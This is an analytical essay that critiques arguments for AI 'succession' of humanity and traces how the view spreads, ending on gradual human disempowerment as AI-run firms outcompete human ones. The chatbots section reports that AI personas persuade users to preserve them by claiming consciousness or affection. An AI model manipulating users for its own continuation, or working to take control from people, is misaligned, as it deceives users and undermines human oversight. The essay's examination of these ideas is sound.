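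Sutton gave a version of this argument at a conference in Toronto in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that in some contexts we might regard them more as citizens than as tools. Sutton excluded some AI systems, such as self-driving cars.

Even if he is right, citizens can live alongside one another. Men didn't have to leave the country when women won the vote, and if machines one day deserve the vote too, it doesn't follow that humans should disappear. The first two premises support equal consideration, but the argument for replacement needs another premise.

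Successionists could add that machines will make better use of the world. Suppose that the energy needed to support one human could run ten machines, each with a life as good as a human's. If we ought to create as much wellbeing as possible, all spare energy should go to machines. But this argument depends entirely on the claim that we ought to maximise total wellbeing, which isn't specific to machines. The same claim implies that people in a rich country should stop having children and give their land to people who could be just as happy on a tenth of the income. Most people who oppose racism don't think that doing so commits them to this conclusion.

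Some successionists will accept it anyway. They can also say that a gentle replacement hurts nobody, because humans just have fewer children. This is a better reply, but it still doesn't justify the charge of speciesism, because a couple who want a baby aren't being unfair to the robot they could have bought instead.

Faggella's version has a different problem. Kulveit quotes him describing a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents". If superior minds may push aside lesser ones, then we may do what we like to mice, which is what opponents of speciesism have campaigned against. David Shapiro (2026), who says he used to believe in replacement, adds in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that even morally flawed humans try to preserve other forms of life, whereas machines might not care about life at all.

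### Purpose on a cosmic scale

Daniel Faggella thinks of consciousness as a flame that should keep burning whether or not humans carry it. He also uses the word "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. On this view, humans matter because they carry something that something else might carry further. According to Landymore, Faggella told the Wall Street Journal that opposable thumbs will not be the "eternal locus of all moral value".

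Faggella is surely right that thumbs aren't what makes life valuable, but people who worry about human extinction are usually thinking about their grandchildren, or music, or the fact that nobody will speak Welsh. He needs to show that what is good about such things is a general quantity that could be moved to something non-human without loss. Someone who loves her husband doesn't love him as a quantity of kindness and wit, and wouldn't happily swap him for a man with more of both.

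Faggella can answer that we shouldn't run the universe according to our personal attachments. Shapiro asks, "Says who?" The answer might be true, but it is a moral claim and needs a moral argument.

#### Thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism offers the most scientific-looking of these ideas. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a passage of the movement's principles in which its founder Guillaume Verdon, writing as "Beff Jezos", claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures where matter has become able to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do useful work. Entropy is, loosely, disorder, and it rises when useful energy turns into waste heat. Life is matter that is good at this conversion. The movement aims to acknowledge the process and help speed it up, and intelligent machines would presumably be very good at capturing and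 using free energy.

Verdon cites real physics, including the work of Jeremy England and a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem. A closely related formula compares the chance that a small system follows some path with the chance that it follows the same path backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat that the system gives off along the forward path, T is the temperature of its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse, which helps explain why matches burn but burnt matches never turn back into fresh ones.

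The formula compares a process with its reverse, not two different futures, so it doesn't imply that the future which burns more energy is exponentially more likely. England has suggested that under some conditions matter tends to settle into arrangements that absorb energy well, a much more limited claim than Verdon's.

Even if Verdon's physics were completely right, nothing would follow about what we should do. David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step, and Verdon's argument is a clear example. A forest fire turns free energy into waste heat very efficiently, yet nobody thinks we have a duty to start one. And if the universe exponentially favours this future, there is little need for a movement to speed it along.

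A supporter could reply that he values growth and intelligence for their own sake, and that physics only shows how to get more of them. That position is coherent, but it means physics isn't his reason for thinking them good. People who don't value growth as he does can accept the physics and still want humanity to survive.

The idea probably appeals in part because it lets someone trained in physics skip moral philosophy. It also makes a programmer's job sound grander, since speeding up a chip by 3 per cent counts as helping a cosmic process along.

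#### The bootloader

In 2014, Elon Musk said he hoped humanity was not just the "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. In 2026, he used the same image to describe a great success. His attitude had changed while his forecast scarcely had, which illustrates that people who accept the forecast can still choose whether to welcome it.

Ginevra Lily Davis describes in Arena how Musk came to this view. In 2012 he told Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that he wanted colonies on Mars in case a disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that if the disaster was a hostile superintelligence, it could follow people to Mars. Musk had no answer. Davis reads his 2025 post as a sign that he had looked for one for over a decade and then given up.

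Davis herself makes the fullest case that being a bootloader is something to be glad about. She writes that "Man evolved to mine the silicon", and thinks that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life in the sense that cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's beak. Nobody designed the beak, but cracking nuts explains its shape and is what it mostly does. Similarly, she argues, carbon can form living things by itself and silicon can't, so a world needs creatures like us before it can have digital minds. She thinks making those minds will probably be the most important thing we ever do.

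Davis knows that it isn't enough to explain why we are here and what we are for. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined humans discovering that aliens had bred us for food, which would explain both but would be no comfort. So Davis adds that a satisfying meaning of life has to be good, and cosmic in scale yet connected to our daily lives.

Superintelligence would certainly be cosmic in scale, and Davis finds a personal connection to it in how companies train AI. They use nearly everything people have written, so almost anyone who has posted online leaves a small trace in the AI. Many readers will consider a trace of their old forum posts a weak form of immortality, though perhaps no weaker than having their name on a park bench.

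Davis's argument is weakest on the remaining condition, that the superintelligence must be worth creating, which she herself calls the "most tenuous" part. She replies to doubters that there is no reason in advance to think digital minds would have worse moral judgement than ours, but that doesn't give us a reason to think their judgement would be good. Earlier in the essay, she says that a superintelligence would only have to be indifferent to us to destroy everything we hold dear. If we can't predict its values, we are gambling, and Davis more or less accepts this when she calls creating it humanity's greatest act of trust and hope.

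The step from importance to purpose is also doubtful. The death of the dinosaurs made room for mammals and eventually for us, and nothing else about the dinosaurs had such large consequences, but it doesn't follow that their purpose was to make way for us.

Landymore objects that successionists contradict themselves by treating humanity as expendable while also giving it a vital role in the cosmos. This isn't really a contradiction, since humanity could be essential to reaching a goal and expendable afterwards. But it is fair to ask why that goal matters. Davis responds to the bootloader metaphor by pointing out that a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader after starting up. Deleting it would be unwise, because the computer couldn't start again without one.

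### What will happen anyway

Sutton gave Patel an argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so we will get superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

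Patel accepted all four. The second and third look fairly likely, given how fast AI has improved. The first is true today, but countries without a common view of the world have still banned whole classes of weapons. The fourth is doubtful for humans, since the cleverest people in a country seldom run it, although a mind far beyond ours might be different. Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds. He says that succession will be to AI or to "augmented humans", so a world full of people with better brains would fulfil his prediction.

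Sutton was careful to tell Patel that the outcome could be good or bad. He was less careful in the abstract of *The future of AI*, his February 2026 talk for the UCLA mathematics institute IPAM. The abstract suggests that we can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, "in which case" we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability alone doesn't justify embracing something, since death is also inevitable and we don't usually embrace it on other people's behalf.

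The best reply is that we can't have a duty to prevent what we can't prevent, so there is no point in being miserable about it. That seems right if we really can't prevent it. But it supports making peace with the outcome, whereas Sutton recommends pride. Someone can believe something close to Sutton's forecast without drawing his conclusion. A man who is building superintelligence at a big AI laboratory told Teslo that it could no longer be stopped and would end with an AI in charge of us, but that this was not his preferred outcome.

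The longest recent defence of inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the bottom despite any obstacles in its way.

Their evidence comes from the history of invention. In 1886, Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, so we would still have telephones if Bell had died young. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs had irrigation, tax officials and a standing army, though their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for more than 10,000 years.

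But "somebody will invent it" is a much weaker claim than "our choices don't matter". Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of whether we can control a powerful technology, and think we failed it because many countries built them. Yet most countries never did, and people have chosen not to use one in war since 1945. Human cloning looks like another case of lasting restraint. Barnett and colleagues answer that a cloning programme would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. That's reasonable, but it means their theory applies only to technologies whose benefits are quick and enormous.

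In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects total determinism because he thinks we can still influence which technologies come first. The order could matter a lot. A world that learns how to make AI safe five years before it gets superintelligence will probably do better than one that learns five years after, even if both end up with the same inventions.

Historical examples can't fully settle this. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that prominent debates about the future of AI are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about material facts. The telephone, for example, can support either side, depending on whether you think its invention or how people used it mattered more.

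Kulveit lists the Mechanize essay among the raw materials for successionism, but the essay argues that machines will do all the jobs, not that they should replace humanity. It calls this outcome inevitable and argues separately that people should welcome it, citing medical cures, abundance and an end to chronic pain. These are all benefits to humans, who would have to be around to enjoy them.

The claim that automation is inevitable is still useful to Mechanize. If the only choice is between speeding up automation and waiting for someone else to do it, people who join the company bear little responsibility for the result. The essay ends by asking whether readers want "to help accelerate the inevitable" and announcing that the company is hiring software engineers.

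### A low opinion of people

Replacement also sounds better to people who have a low opinion of humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a post in which Faggella said that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. Sutton told Patel, in milder terms, that he is more open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad" and humanity's track record is not very good.

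One argument for replacement is that humans are cruel, foolish and bad at running things, that a better kind of being is possible, and that the better kind should therefore take over. An engineer might find this natural, because it is often easier to rewrite software full of old bugs than to fix it. Many people who aren't engineers share this low opinion of humans, especially those who feel guilty about factory farming or the climate.

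Patel replied, reasonably, that a bad present is no evidence that a particular change will improve it. Someone in Russia in the early 1900s could rightly think that the tsar was ruining the country, but he should still have asked what kind of revolution he was being offered before joining it. Sutton answered that we should try to make the future good, but not feel entitled to have it our way just because we were here first. He thinks it is more appropriate to look after our families and our own goals than to try to control how the whole world turns out.

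This kind of modesty is appealing, but it is also a reason not to build a machine that might take over the planet, since building one is at least as ambitious as trying to stop one. And most people's local goals include having grandchildren, which they can't pursue if the species ends.

Sutton also thinks we have less control to lose than we imagine. Faggella titled his interview with Sutton *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and Sutton made a similar point to Patel when he said that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs. That's true, but people who are unhappy about having only one vote among millions don't usually want to give it up.

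Shapiro argues that Faggella's view is right only if humanity is inferior, unworthy of preservation and beyond redemption. This seems too strong. Derek Shiller, for example, thinks we should make way for artificial creatures because their lives would be better. Contempt for humans makes replacement easier to accept, but Shiller's argument doesn't depend on it.

It also fits badly with the first argument. If AI deserves to inherit the world because it is made in our image, it has presumably inherited our faults too, so a successionist who is disgusted by humanity has the same reason to be disgusted by AI.

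### From "could be good" to "will be good"

Philosophers use the term "motte-and-bailey" for a trick in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and returns to the bold one once the criticism stops. The name comes from a kind of medieval castle. People lived in the bailey, a pleasant courtyard that was hard to defend, and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when attackers came.

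The modest claim in Kulveit's charge is that some succession might one day be good, and the bold one is that the succession we are likely to get will be good. The modest claim is easy to defend, because it would be strange if no possible machine civilisation could be good at any time in the next million years. But we can't infer from it whether to welcome whatever the AI companies produce in the next ten years.

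Kulveit says that successionist arguments "often" have this form, but gives no example. The thinkers discussed here mostly defend the modest claim when they are more careful. Faggella says the successor has to be worthy, and Davis says it has to be good, though she admits she can't promise that. In 1994, Moravec wanted humans to stay on Earth and keep their pensions and votes. Sutton comes closest to Kulveit's description, because he granted Patel that succession could go badly and then wrote in an abstract that we should simply embrace it. He may just have left out the qualification because abstracts are short.

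Peter Thiel's remarks show the risk of quoting people at their worst moment. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) recounts an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. People tend to remember that Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. But Thiel then said yes, and gave the transhumanist explanation that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

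A person can also get from the modest claim to something like the bold one without trickery, by accepting a gamble. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, a future run by a worthy successor is worth 10, and a future run by an unworthy one is worth nothing. If there is a 15 per cent chance that the successor will be worthy, replacing ourselves has an expected value of 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, which is higher than the 1 we would get by keeping humans in charge. So a successionist might sincerely think both that replacement will probably go badly and that we should go ahead with it.

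The numbers are made up, and the sum leaves out the question of who has the right to risk everyone else's lives. But even on its own terms, it supports waiting. If fifty years of research would raise the chance of a worthy successor to 50 per cent, waiting is worth 5. Someone who talks only about worthy successors but is in a great hurry either thinks waiting won't help or has returned to the view from the courtyard.

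### A salvation story

Many critics think that successionism is a religion in disguise, and that none of these arguments is what really attracts people to it. *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology (their beliefs about how the world will end) is shaping how they develop AI. The title of Drago's reply to Mechanize contains a related joke about Calvinists, who believed God had decided in advance who would be saved.

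Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the comparison in the most detail, drawing on the scholar Robert Geraci's 2008 work on "apocalyptic AI". Thelot finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: the world is corrupt, a prophet announces that something is coming, a time of trials follows, humanity's survival is at stake, a higher power intervenes, and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, the corruption is our frail bodies and limited minds, the trials include mass unemployment, and the higher power is the researcher who works out how to align superintelligence just in time.

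The comparison to religion has some merit, and Davis makes it herself. She thinks only religions have ever given people a meaning of life that was both cosmic and personal, and she offers superintelligence as a replacement that needs no supernatural beings. Someone who misses that kind of meaning may well be drawn to her essay, whatever they think of the evidence about silicon.

But Thelot is mainly describing people who fear that AI will kill everyone, and most of them are horrified by successionism. If the same six stages describe both camps, they can't explain why someone joins one and not the other. The stages would also fit an astronomer who had spotted an asteroid heading for Earth. Thelot concludes from the resemblance that warnings about AI matter less for policy and are more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties, but we would want to check the astronomer's observations before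 saying that about an asteroid.

Successionism also doesn't fit a story about salvation very well, because the believers don't get saved. The dinner party host who planned to upload himself has a heaven to look forward to, but someone who expects humans to die out and leave the stars to machines does not. He is more like a soldier who dies for his country, which people do with or without a religion.

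A survey could test the religious explanation, though nobody seems to have done one. If successionism fills a gap that religion left, people who have lost their faith should be more drawn to it than colleagues who are still religious or never were.

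## How the view travels and whom it reaches

For decades, people had to seek out books such as Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* to find the view that machines should inherit the world. In June 2025, about a hundred people heard much the same thing at a party in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Faggella's symposia

Daniel Faggella hosted the party, which he called "Worthy Successor". According to Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, Faggella boasted on LinkedIn that his guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future*, in Today's General Counsel, a magazine for company lawyers, adds that guests came from the major AI laboratories. The speakers included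 the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson and the writer Ginevra Davis, who thinks building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life.

Speakers talked about AI discovering universal values that humans have never noticed. They wanted developers to teach machines to pursue "the good", and worried that humans might otherwise enslave something that can suffer. Faggella referred to Spinoza and Nietzsche. He told WIRED that people at the big laboratories know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it because "the incentives don't permit it". He described the event as advocacy for slowing AI down, "if anything", to make sure humanity is going in the right direction.

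The September symposium in New York had a more political guest list. Sigal Samuel reported in Vox that it included people from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy, as well as AI company staff. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The audience loudly applauded Faggella's own talk, in which he said that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly.

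The audience agreed less than the applause suggests. When a couple of dozen people moved on to a hotel balcony for drinks, Samuel found both transhumanists and people who wanted our descendants to leave humanity behind altogether. She had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't find out how senior the cheerful AI company researcher was or whether his colleagues think he is a crank.

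Faggella chose the guests at both events, so the share of believers in the room mostly reflects whom he knows. The events do show that he can get staff from leading AI companies to spend an evening on the subject, which may matter even if the numbers are small. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, that very few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, which is why companies offer packages of $100 million to poach them. She thinks these people's personal beliefs can decide what they build and whom they sell it to.

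It's much less clear that the symposia convert anybody. Debating societies measure this by taking a vote before and after. If the number of Faggella's 100 guests who favoured a worthy successor had risen from 60 to 62, the event would mainly have brought together people who already agreed, whereas a rise from 20 to 50 would have shown that it was very persuasive.

### Articles and podcasts

Far more people read about the San Francisco party than went to it, and most of the coverage was unfriendly. Tangermann called the guests' vision of the future largely fantastical. Today's General Counsel reported that experts had met to discuss what comes after humanity, then added, "Surprise! It's AI." Samuel went on The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, to discuss her article in an episode about why worshipping AI is dangerous.

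Hostile coverage can still spread an idea. If a million people read that some technologists want machines to replace us, and one in 10,000 finds the thought appealing, the view gains 100 sympathisers, as many people as attended Faggella's party. The other 999,900 may dislike the view more, or may have first heard of it from coverage that presented it as alarming.

Some criticism also loses force over time. Tangermann dismissed the symposium partly because the language models of June 2025 still failed at basic tasks, and Kulveit expects that kind of objection to look worse every year.

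Podcasts give successionists more room to make their case. Faggella interviews people for hours on The Trajectory, and Richard Sutton explained to Dwarkesh Patel why he thinks succession is inevitable. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* complained that large podcasts were still giving the ideology a platform, and that LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, tolerated it intellectually. But Patel disagreed with Sutton about a good deal, and a listener might come away agreeing with either. Download counts don't measure how many people a podcast has convinced.

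### The people who pay for acceleration

The e/acc movement has had more powerful supporters than Faggella. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Sam Altman posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". Garry Tan of Y Combinator and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan invested in Verdon's company, which aims to build the world's most efficient computers.

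These are mostly endorsements of speed, although Vox presents them as heavyweights coming on board with the successionist vision. Altman was boasting about how fast he moves. Tan says that more technology means more humans. Srinivasan is a leading advocate of "network states", new communities outside the control of existing governments, which would presumably need people to live in them. Investing in a computer company is also mainly evidence that the investor expects it to sell computers.

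The most instructive case is Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* Kulveit quotes as raw material for successionism because it celebrates power and borrows from an Italian Futurist who also helped write the Fascist Manifesto. But in the same passage, Andreessen writes that we "will always be the masters of technology, not mastered by technology", a claim few successionists would endorse. He may be wrong about whether humans can stay in charge of machines much cleverer than they are, and his preferred policies might get us replaced by accident, but he is promising his readers that humans will stay in control.

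Even Torres, who says the idea of replacing our species with separate AIs has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, doesn't think Peter Thiel endorses it.

One could separate the two views by asking a backer of fast AI development what he would do if he learned that it was going to kill everyone. If he wants AI quickly because it will cure diseases, he should want to slow down, since the people he hopes to cure would die, but if he wants machines to inherit the universe, he may see no reason to slow down.

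Some people speed up AI without enthusiasm for either speed or replacement. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) calls their attitude "doomer accelerationism". When they are optimistic, these people think that pressing on will help us work out how to control AI. At other times they admit that it won't, but they can't think of anything else to do and hope for the best. The article attributes this attitude to a crisis of humanism, in which people who had taken the value of human agency for granted came to imagine machines outdoing them at everything from industry to philosophy.

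This resembles Kulveit's uneasy builder, though someone else described it two years before he did. It is also a plausible halfway stage to successionism, since a man who hopes things will turn out for the best might eventually decide that any outcome is for the best. But Palladium describes him only as resigned to the outcome, and he might just as well quit.

Backers of fast AI can also spread successionism without believing it. An interest in start-ups may lead someone to follow Andreessen, look up the "patron saints" he names, and find Verdon's remark that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology. That reader may ignore the remark, or may see the idea for the first time as something a successful person might think.

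### Chatbots

Kulveit also suspects that AI systems now spread softened versions of successionism. Chatbots play characters, or personas, each with its own manner and opinions. Kulveit thinks that where nobody moderates these personas, the ones that last and get copied are those that persuade people to look after them. A persona does this better if it claims to be conscious, seems to love its user, or brings out the user's protective instincts. Such personas often talk about a partnership between humans and AI, and offer grand theories of history.

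AI companies have reasons to discourage successionist views in their assistants. They want the assistants to seem harmless, and often instruct them to deny being conscious and to appear content with serving people. Kulveit places two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in between. Both would grant that succession was possible in theory while stressing that humans should be protected. Companies replace their models so often that this description may already be out of date.

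He concludes that chatbots mostly pass on talk of "partnership", "cosmic evolution" and the moral standing of AI, rather than open calls for AI to replace humans. He admits the overall effect is unclear.

This softness arises because a persona lasts only as long as somebody keeps talking to it, and most users would presumably rather hear about a partnership than about their own disposal. But it is also a reason to doubt that chatbots are spreading successionism at all. A person can adore a chatbot, or campaign for its rights, and still want there to be people. *Alignment and Succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, draws a similar distinction using an imagined engineered forest with peaches, fireflies and no mosquitoes. The writer thinks the forest would be awesome but wouldn't want it to replace all the others.

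So Kulveit's suggestion also requires that talking to these personas leads people to assign AI a higher moral standing, and that this makes them more willing to be replaced by it. The second claim looks doubtful, because the case for giving AI equal consideration doesn't imply that AI should replace humans.

Researchers could test both steps at once by randomly assigning volunteers to spend a month with either a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious or an equally friendly one that doesn't. Before and after the month, they would ask all the volunteers for their views on AI rights and on AI replacing humans. If support for AI rights rose but support for replacement didn't, chatbots would be spreading an idea different from successionism and milder. Recording what chatbots say would not be enough to settle this, because people don't adopt every opinion they hear from one.

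Chatbots also help whoever uses them, including critics of successionism. Kulveit thanks Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 for comments on his essay attacking the view.

If Kulveit's worry is justified, this channel reaches a different audience from Faggella's. A lonely student who falls for an AI persona has never trained a model, and so has no guilt about building AI to relieve. If many successionists came to the view this way, discomfort about building AI could explain less of its spread.

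### Who joins and who stays

Successionism repels most people who hear about it, so the channels that spread it can't explain why a few accept it. Kulveit says those few need the comfort it offers. But people who hate the idea of AI replacing humanity may avoid the industry or leave it, which could make successionism unusually common among AI engineers even if working on AI had never changed anyone's mind.

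Suppose that 2 per cent of computer science graduates are comfortable with replacement, and that they are twice as likely as other graduates to take a job in AI. Among the new recruits there will be 4 comfortable people for every 98 others. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the comfortable ones leave each year, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. After ten years, the ratio of comfortable people to others among those who remain is

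(4 / 98) × (0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.070.

That makes their share about 6.5 per cent, more than three times their share among the graduates, though nobody has changed their mind. The rates are invented but not extreme.

A survey of people in their tenth year of work couldn't show whether selection or rationalisation explains the pattern. Researchers would need to follow the same people from before their first job, including those who later leave. If selection explains the pattern, each person's answers should stay roughly the same over the years, and those who leave should have been less comfortable with replacement on their first day than those who stay. If rationalisation explains it, people should grow more comfortable with replacement after they start work.

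Sun offers some evidence about who joins AI companies, though it comes from her own acquaintances. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and work at these companies, and had shaped their dissertations to get hired. Sun also knows many independent writers and policy researchers who have joined them. With so many people joining, even a slight difference between those who join and those who don't could change what a company's staff believe.

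But the reason Sun kept hearing was fear of joining a "permanent underclass". People in AI circles tell each other that, once machines do the work, anyone without shares in an AI company will have no economic power and their children will suffer. That reason should attract people who care a great deal about their own future and their children's, and such people seem unlikely to become successionists.

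AI companies also attract people who worry about AI. 80,000 Hours hears from many people who want jobs at these companies because they hope to make the technology go well. Sun says that plenty of people others would call doomers already work there. She suggests that an executive who doesn't care much about safety might pretend to, because he can't hire the best researchers otherwise. So we can't assume that AI companies attract more people who are comfortable with AI replacing humans than people who dread it.

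When someone resigns in alarm, as Jacob Coxon did, the people who remain are on average slightly more comfortable than the group was before. Others never apply. Sun says that if she thought a technology might take millions of jobs and had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, she probably wouldn't build it.

Selection by investors could have a larger effect, because one person can decide whether a company exists. Sun recounts that DeepMind almost ran out of money in its early days, when venture capitalists thought its founders were strange and noticed that they had no business plan. Luke Nosek of Founders Fund backed it anyway, because he believed that AGI ought to be possible and would be about the coolest thing anyone could invent. Nosek was not trying to bring about the end of humanity, but a rich successionist could fund a company in the same way without having to change anyone's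 opinion.

### The rewards of sounding unbothered

People also take up opinions because their friends admire them. Sun has called "doomer" the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She says accelerationists use it for people who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. She has also noticed more "vice signalling", where founders make their companies sound as wicked as possible. One start-up, Cluely, used the slogan "Cheat on everything". Mechanize says it will automate all human labour.

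In company like this, a young man who is calm about human extinction may seem braver and more far-sighted than one who worries about it. Calling humans "monkeys" could make him look cool and rebellious.

The reward for successionist talk depends on the audience. Sun says that contempt for doomers is most common among venture capitalists and start-up founders, and is weaker in the AI laboratories. Qureshi, who interviewed her, notes that technical safety work has kept its standing partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Faggella complains that incentives keep people at the big laboratories quiet, which suggests that successionist talk isn't rewarded there either. But he has an interest in saying so, because he promotes his own forum as the only place to have a forbidden conversation. The guests in New York didn't want Samuel to print their names, and Shapiro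 observes that the socially acceptable response to successionists is to call them deranged.

Successionist views earn respect at some San Francisco parties and lose it almost everywhere else. People who adopt them for status should therefore sound bolder when they join the start-up scene, quieter once they have to testify to a parliament, and perhaps bold again when they retire. This pattern shouldn't depend much on whether they work on AI, because a podcast host can earn the same admiration as an engineer. People who adopt the views to justify their work to themselves need them even in private, so they should keep them after a promotion makes them embarrassing, and should still report them in an anonymous survey.

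Qureshi suggested to Sun that these people were probably just posturing. Sun partly agreed. She thinks talk of a permanent underclass is in many ways an edgy joke, and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she has met young workers who chose their jobs because of it. She thinks such jokes let people express things that would be awkward to say seriously.

Posturing can also turn into belief. Students who wrote essays in favour of higher fees became slightly less opposed to them. Similarly, a man may start defending human replacement at parties because it gets a laugh, and end up meaning it. A journalist who met him only then would assume he had thought the matter through.

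### Hearing a good argument

Sun believes that some of the influential people she talked to are indifferent about human control for intellectual reasons. We normally accept this kind of explanation for opinions we don't mind. If a colleague says she became a vegetarian after reading a book about farming, we rarely look for a hidden source of discomfort.

If people adopt successionist views because of arguments, they should change their minds soon after a particular book or conversation, at any stage of their careers. A student or a dentist who follows the same argument should be about as likely to accept it as someone with ten years at an AI company. A convert who leaves AI to design bridges should keep the belief, because the argument is as good as it was before.

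An experiment could be more informative than career histories. Researchers could give AI engineers and bridge engineers the best available argument for replacement that needs no special knowledge of AI, such as the one about widening the moral circle. Suppose that 2 per cent of each group accept replacement beforehand. If 5 per cent of each accept it afterwards, the argument is persuasive and being an AI engineer makes no difference. If the share rises to 8 per cent among AI engineers but only 3 per cent among bridge engineers, the AI engineers were probably readier to be convinced. Most likely the argument and the AI engineers' readiness would both matter to some degree, since even people who badly want a conclusion usually need an argument for it.

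People who abandon successionism may also help explain why it spreads. David Shapiro opens his essay on successionism by saying that he used to believe it, and he still calls the arguments compelling. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which classifies life by how much of itself it can change, impressed him. Trees and insects (Life 1.0) adapt almost entirely through evolution. Humans (Life 2.0) can also learn and pass on what they know. Machines (Life 3.0) could redesign their own hardware as well as their software. Shapiro thinks that nothing in physics makes the human form the limit of intelligence, and that machines will surpass us at almost everything that matters.

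Shapiro gave up the step from there to our replacement. One of his reasons is that people want to survive, so there is no money in replacing humanity, and "No AI God will get investors". This argument is weak, because investors are already funding superintelligence, which could replace us even if they don't intend it to. He acknowledges this possibility when he imagines people handing over one decision after another for generations, though he isn't convinced that it will happen. He also thinks we might use superintelligence to perfect the human body instead of leaving it behind, and that humanity may be a "metastable attractor state", roughly a condition that only a hard push would get us out of. Finally, he argues that nobody has shown that we have a duty to step aside.

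Shapiro seems to have changed his mind because of an argument. He kept the forecast but decided that the moral conclusion didn't follow from it, so he dropped the conclusion. But Kulveit could reply that Shapiro has replaced one comforting belief with another, since "it would be good for machines to replace us" and "they probably won't" both ease the same fear. A cynic could add that an essay against replacing humanity is likely to please more of its readers than one in favour. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what Shapiro was reading and working on, and whom he was spending time with, when he began to doubt his old belief. A diary from those months would be better evidence than an essay he wrote after making up his mind.

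## The dispute inside AI companies over handing control to AI

David Shapiro stopped believing that machines should replace us, but he could still imagine people handing them one decision after another for generations. In autumn 2026, people at the leading AI companies argued in public about whether this would happen and whether some of their colleagues wanted it to. Humanity would survive such a handover, and the idea seems to have many more supporters than successionism, so it matters whether supporting it makes people more likely to welcome our replacement.

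### Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, runs a small team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which launched the team's blog, he said its main question was how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency. He added that posts would give their writers' views, not OpenAI's. OpenAI published his essay *The Silent Consensus* with the same disclaimer. The essay was adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October.

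Ball says technologists have plenty of positive visions, including flying cars and nuclear fusion, despite the common complaint that they have none. But he says they lack a positive vision of how our institutions will work. The vision of institutions he encounters most often is that humans will no longer be in charge, which people sometimes whisper but more often leave others to infer.

He explains how it could happen with an imaginary company:

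1. The company's AI systems do nearly everything, including research, manufacturing, negotiating contracts and deciding what to invest in.
2. They do it better than rival companies where people work with AI's help, so human involvement only slows the company down.
3. The managers and owners therefore have a strong incentive to stop interfering.
4. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, competition pushes humans out of control of commerce, and markets may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

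This can happen even if most managers refuse to go along with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms run by people produce 95 per cent of an industry's output and grow by 5 per cent a year, while firms run by AI produce the other 5 per cent and grow by 15 per cent a year. The AI-run firms will have about a quarter of the industry after twenty years and two-thirds after forty, even though none of the other firms has changed its policy or shrunk.

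The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same process in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects those who give AIs more control to win at the expense of those who give them less, in government and culture as well as business.

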